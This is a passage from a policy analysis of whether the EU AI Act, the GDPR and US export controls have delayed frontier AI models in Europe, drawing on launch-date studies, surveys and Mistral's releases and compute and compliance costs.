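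The rules would have blocked none of the six releases, but they would have blocked the last two if the developers had made the parameters public. AISI's tests with the safeguards off are a poor guide to what an ordinary user can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. They are a much better guide to what people could do with a downloadable copy, because they could remove the safeguards themselves. A European company that had built either GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos could not have convincingly called the risk of publishing its parameters acceptable, so Measure 4.2 would have forbidden that release until the company could make the safeguards permanent.

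The prohibition might not have kept such abilities out of circulation for long. CEPS argues that one developer's restraint works only until another publishes an equally capable model, and estimates that downloadable models are about six months behind. It also doubts that the EU could do much about a file that people copy from site to site. This would have been the most frustrating outcome for a European company whose business depends on downloadable models, because the rules would have stopped it from publishing, while a competitor outside the Commission's practical reach might have published a similar model a few months later.

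## What European launch dates and Mistral's record show

Launch dates are more direct evidence than the delays estimated for the six releases, which rest on judgements about what each company could have finished in time. If the AI Act were holding up frontier models, Europeans should have waited longer than Americans for new ones since its rules for them began to apply in August 2025, and longer still since the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. Mistral's record is another test, because the company is European and has released models under the rules since they began.

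### Eight years of launch dates

The most thorough comparison is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by GovAI, a centre for AI policy research. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared launches in the EU and the United Kingdom with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

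The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of the releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, or about 41 and 26 models. The study counts 68 cases, so a model affected in both places apparently counts twice. GovAI attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, limited language support or a product that was not ready.

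Meta held back the most, delaying or withholding about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK. The most capable models usually arrived on time. Among the models that have topped Epoch AI's capabilities index, the researchers report only one late arrival, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. People in the EU waited 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app, although European developers could build on it from the first day. The wait ended before the AI Act entered into force.

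The researchers found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model. It could not have done so for most of the eight years they studied, because Chapter V applied only in the last ten months, and the Commission could not enforce it during that time. Delays became rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model came late to the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had built up experienced compliance teams and regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

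The attributions are tentative because companies rarely explain a delay in full and have a reason to blame regulators when a product is unfinished. The method also cannot detect a delay that affects every market. If OpenAI held back a worldwide launch for three weeks to finish its European paperwork, Americans and Europeans would get the model on the same day and the study would record no delay.

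The study also leaves out features that companies add to existing products, which can reach Europe later than the models do. PulseAugur's *OpenAI expands Codex features to Europe* relays an announcement that several features of OpenAI's coding agent were reaching Europe, including one that lets the agent operate a computer. The announcement also covered the UK and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply, so the Act is unlikely to explain the delay.

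In one well-known case, the press did blame the AI Act. OpenAI brought a new ChatGPT voice feature to the EU late in 2024, and journalists pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. Taylor Wessing (2024) considered the connection unclear because the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. The ban also did not apply until February 2025, months after OpenAI announced the European release in October 2024.

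### How data protection law delays a model

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Companies need a legal basis for using such data, including the names, photographs and opinions in the billions of web pages used to train a model. Developers usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people whose data they use. They must also handle objections and erasure requests, and data is hard to erase once a model has learned from it. Pictures and recordings contain faces and voices, which may be why GovAI found greater barriers for images, audio and live video than for text.

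Meta announced in June 2024 that it could not bring upgrades of its Llama products to Europe for the time being. According to Taylor Wessing, Meta cited the GDPR and scrutiny by the Irish Data Protection Commission. Meta then decided to withhold its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU but release a text-only version there. European companies could not use the withheld models in their own products, even though Meta was offering them under an open licence.

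ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta planned to release the models in the UK. The UK had kept the GDPR in its national law, so the wording of the law cannot explain the difference. GovAI attributes it to EU regulators enforcing the rules more aggressively and clarifying them more slowly. The EU's data protection authorities did not publish a joint opinion on training AI models until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared.

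The clearest example of a European authority forcing a leading AI product off the market also comes from data protection law. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country, including GPT-4, which it had released two weeks earlier. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls.

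The GDPR applies more widely than the AI Act to developers based in Europe. It covers any use of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the Union, wherever the computers are and the people in the data live. If a French company trained a model in Texas on Brazilians' social media posts and sold it only in Brazil, its sales would not bring it under Chapter V of the AI Act. The GDPR would still apply to the training because the company runs the project from France.

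The GDPR applies to a Californian company with no office in Europe only if it offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. The company can train its model, launch in America and resolve its European legal position later. A Parisian company needs a legal basis before it starts collecting web pages, and an unresolved dispute with the French regulator could delay its launch everywhere. Building frontier models in Europe would therefore have risked delaying them worldwide, while American developers could limit such delays to the European market.

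It is hard to say how long those delays would have been. The 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus gives a rough idea, but Anthropic had little reason to hurry while it was already selling the model in America, and a European company would have started the legal work much earlier. The GDPR does not prevent a European company from training models, since Mistral has operated under it since its founding in 2023 and has released models regularly.

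The EU may make this easier. A separate Digital Omnibus on data rules was before the European Parliament when Euronews covered the GovAI study. The proposal would have confirmed legitimate interests as a legal basis for training AI, but the trade association CCIA Europe says member states removed that part in their compromise text.

### Launches since enforcement began

Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that GovAI's researchers cautioned that enforcement of the AI Act could create new barriers. The launches since August 2026 are therefore the first real test of whether it does, though they are few and their European dates are not always easy to confirm.

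The best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the model's EU release to 3 September. It launched elsewhere on the same day, initially for selected customers, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI described the same plan on its Lithuanian website, saying that a limited number of organisations would get the model first and all paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. OpenAI last updated the summary on 2 September, so the document was ready before the launch.

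The summary also covers later releases in the same model's lifecycle. That may be why AIAL's running tracker has no separate summary for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November. As of 2 December, the tracker also had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Meta's Muse Wonder among either the published or the missing summaries. A missing entry is not evidence of a delay, but it leaves GPT-6 Astra as the only firm same-day comparison among these models.

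Companies have sometimes released models before completing their paperwork. By early December, AIAL had found 80 summaries, about twice as many as in August, but its list of missing ones had also grown to 46, including those for GPT-5.6 Sol and several Gemini models. Some European launches may therefore have been on time partly because companies left the documents for later.

OpenAI's summary names OpenAI Ireland, a Dublin company, as the model's provider. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, likewise names Anthropic Ireland and gives 23 July as the date the model reached the EU market. Both companies state that they need no authorised representative. By their own account, two leading developers already supply their models through European companies.

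### The American restrictions of June 2026

US export controls caused Europe's most abrupt loss of access to a frontier model in 2026. In mid-June the US government imposed them on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) reports that European companies lost access immediately, but predicts little economic damage because the models had only just come out and few firms could have built a business on them.

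Anthropic announced on 30 June that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls, and said it would begin restoring access the next day (statement reposted by Willison, 2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, which was short compared with the wait for Claude 3 Opus, but customers could plan for a late launch more easily than for the sudden loss of a model they were already using. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

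If a European company had built Fable 5, the US government could not have withdrawn it from European customers so directly, though it might still have had some influence. The Recursive, which covers technology in south-eastern Europe, notes that even a company that moved to Europe would depend on American chips and cloud services, and that a government can exert influence by controlling just one essential part of the supply chain. The article also reports that Austria had urged the EU to try to attract Anthropic, with stable European law as one of the attractions.

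### Where the 60 per cent figure comes from

Surveys of smaller companies suggest that regulation causes far more delay than the launch dates indicate. Commentators often repeat that nearly 60 per cent of AI developers in the EU and UK have delayed launches because of regulation. Two lawyers at DLA Piper cited the figure in an opinion piece for the FII Institute without naming the survey. TechRound's *The EU AI Act Comes Into Force This August* dated the figure to February 2026.

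The figure is older than that and comes from a survey commissioned by The App Association, a trade group. Jones (2025) covered the results that October in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. TechnoMetrica, the polling firm, published its own account in *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025). The firm questioned 557 owners and senior managers of small technology companies between 26 August and 7 September 2025. About half of the companies developed AI, and the others mainly used it.

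Fourteen per cent of the developers said regulations had "significantly" delayed product development, and 45 per cent said "somewhat". The App Association describes these answers as launch delays, although a company can spend extra weeks on development and still launch on time. The figures also cover regulation of every kind. When TechnoMetrica asked about the causes, 21 per cent named compliance and approval processes and 18 per cent named data privacy and security rules.

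The survey is a poor measure of Chapter V because the chapter's duties had begun less than four weeks earlier and the companies surveyed were small. The median firm had 55 employees, and the median developer expected to spend about $46,000 on AI in 2025. About 69 per cent of the developers used OpenAI's models. Companies like these build on frontier models and have almost none of the duties of the companies that train them.

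By the App Association's count, 58 per cent of small developers in the EU and UK reported delays caused by regulation, compared with 44 per cent in its American survey. If the answers are comparable, reported delays were 14 percentage points more common in Europe. Many European respondents also saw benefits in regulation, with 61 per cent expecting rules to speed up AI adoption by creating clarity and trust, and 59 per cent thinking additional rules would strengthen innovation.

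The survey also found that 60 per cent of the companies faced delays, mostly minor, in accessing AI tools. This is hard to compare with GovAI's 11 per cent, because one late release can affect thousands of firms. Respondents may also have been thinking of product features. A member quoted in the association's summary complained about Apple Intelligence and iPhone Mirroring, which Apple had held back in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

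Apple has close ties to the association that sponsored the survey. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* reported that the company provided more than half of the association's sponsorship revenue in 2020. The Star's *Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group* (2022) reported that former employees said the share was much higher and that Apple privately shaped the group's policy positions. The association's summary of the survey criticises the Digital Markets Act, which Apple has fought. These ties are a reason to rely on the survey's original questions rather than the sponsor's description of them, though they don't make the respondents' answers false.

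The association's estimate of the financial damage, up to $375,000 per firm each year, contains a more basic error. Most of that sum, about $313,000, is supposed to be cost savings lost during a 12-month wait for new AI models. The association starts with a typical firm's annual operating expenses of $1.75 million. It multiplies them by the share of firms that save money with AI, the share facing delays, the share of savings that depends on the delayed models, and the share that firms cannot recover in other ways:

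$1.75 million × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ $312,000

The calculation leaves out the share of costs that AI saves, so it effectively assumes that AI would have saved these firms all their operating expenses. The survey's median saving was 8.9 per cent of costs, and including it reduces the loss to about $28,000.

A newer survey has similar limits. The start-up support organisation DutchBasecamp questioned 155 European founders and released the results with CCIA Europe. Some 45 per cent had paused or cancelled features, and 58 per cent had delayed entering another EU market, according to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*. The founders were describing the effect of overlapping European regulations, so their answers cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act.

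### Mistral's releases

Mistral is a better guide to how the Act affects a European developer of large models. It lobbied against binding rules in 2023 and its chief executive asked for a pause in July 2025, but it then signed the Code of Practice in full. It has continued to release models regularly since, including Mistral Large 3 and the smaller Ministral 3 models in December 2025, new speech models in February 2026 and Mistral Small 4 in March. By May, its news feed also listed Mistral Medium 3.5. Mistral is not publicly known to have blamed the Act for delaying any of these models.

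Mistral seems to have published the documents after the December launch, so they did not hold it up. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 states that the models reached the Union market on 2 December 2025, but it gives the date of its last update as 31 July 2025, four months earlier. The year should probably be 2026, since Open Future found no meaningful summary when the models came out and Maynard's count in July 2026 included none from Mistral. If so, Mistral finished the summary two days before the Commission could start imposing fines.

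AIAL gives the summaries for both Ministral 3 and Mistral Large 3 a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. In August it complained that Mistral had not named its web-crawling software, which publishers need to know to block the crawling. Summaries for two of Mistral's coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, were still missing in December. Much like its American competitors, Mistral has released its models on time, but its paperwork has been late or incomplete.

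Mistral may also have escaped the strictest rules so far. Mistral AI trained Mistral Large 3 from scratch on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips but has not published the amount of computation. The model has 675 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that only some of them, about 41 billion, take part in processing each token. Putting that smaller number into the formula for training computation gives the number of tokens needed to reach the systemic-risk threshold:

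D ≈ 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.1 × 10^10) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13

To reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would have needed to train Mistral Large 3 on about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Training on 20 trillion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. The model was therefore probably below the threshold, although computation spent generating synthetic training data could have brought it closer.

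Mistral Large 2, an earlier model, is more likely to have exceeded the compute threshold. Released in July 2024, it is a dense model with 123 billion parameters and would have reached the threshold after training on about 13.6 trillion tokens. Because it came out before August 2025, Mistral has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

If Mistral Large 3 was below the threshold, Mistral's legal duties were light. According to the European Open Source AI Index, Mistral published the parameters under Apache 2.0, a free and open-source licence. That would exempt it from both documentation duties and leave mainly the copyright policy and the training summary. The model's smooth release is good evidence that the Act's basic tier does not delay a European company, but much weaker evidence about the systemic-risk rules, under which no European developer is publicly known to have released a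 new frontier model.

Mistral claimed that, on general prompts, the model matched the best open-weight models, meaning those whose parameters anyone can download. It did not claim to match the strongest closed models. The question is whether the rules or a lack of money kept Mistral from building a model that could.

### Compliance costs and training costs

An H200 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If Mistral achieved 40 per cent of that rate, its 3,000 chips would together perform about 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 96 days. At an assumed price of €2 an hour per chip, the computing time would cost about €14 million.

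Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took fifty times as much computation as the threshold. Mistral's 3,000 chips would have needed more than 13 years to do that much computation, at a cost of nearly €700 million.

There is no comparable public figure for what a frontier developer spends on complying with Chapter V. In TechnoMetrica's survey, the most common answer, from 43 per cent of the small firms, was that compliance would cost between $5,000 and $25,000 a year. But firms like these do not have to test a model for its ability to help with biological weapons. As a rough assumption, suppose a European developer employs 20 people for this work at €200,000 each and pays outside evaluators €1 million. It would spend €5 million a year:

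| Training run | Computation | Time on 3,000 chips | Cost of computing time | Compliance cost as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 96 days | €14 million | 36 per cent |
| The size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 13 years | €700 million | 0.7 per cent |

These shares would be lower if they counted what a developer also spends on researchers, data and failed experiments. They could be higher if strong protection against theft cost far more than €5 million, which is possible. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, it would add only about 7 per cent to the computing bill for a model the size of Grok 4. A company investing €700 million in a model would want to spend some of it on security anyway.

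A developer just above the threshold has a stronger complaint. An extra €5 million could decide whether that company trains a model at all, and the model would be well behind the frontier. The rules could therefore discourage smaller projects that might give a European company experience before it attempts a larger one.

Mistral had raised nearly €3 billion by the time it launched Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, according to Xpert.Digital. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI* records that the company borrowed another €830 million in March 2026 to build a data centre near Paris. Mistral could have paid for a training run the size of Grok 4's, but the computing time alone would have used almost a quarter of the money it had raised by the launch. It would also have needed many more chips to finish in a reasonable time. The assumed €5 million compliance cost is less than 0.2 per cent of the money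 raised.

European developers generally face the same shortage. The Recursive puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly ten times the EU level, and estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier computing capacity. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also says Europe is at a structural disadvantage in raising money on the scale that frontier models require. In a policy playbook for Europe, Mistral AI asks for simpler regulation alongside more talent, investment and computing infrastructure.

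The rules may contribute to the shortage of capital if investors avoid companies that face uncertain duties and large fines, but this effect is hard to find in Mistral's case. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral in September 2025, a month after the duties for general-purpose models began. ASML's chief executive had signed the July letter asking the Commission to postpone those duties.

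The gap is also older than the Act. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022, before Mistral existed and two years before the Act entered into force. The think tank Bruegel, cited in the DLA Piper lawyers' article, has argued against blaming digital regulation for Europe's weakness because European research and development declined over decades. Lighter rules in 2024 could have saved Mistral some legal work, but it would still have lacked the chips to train a model on the scale of Grok 4.
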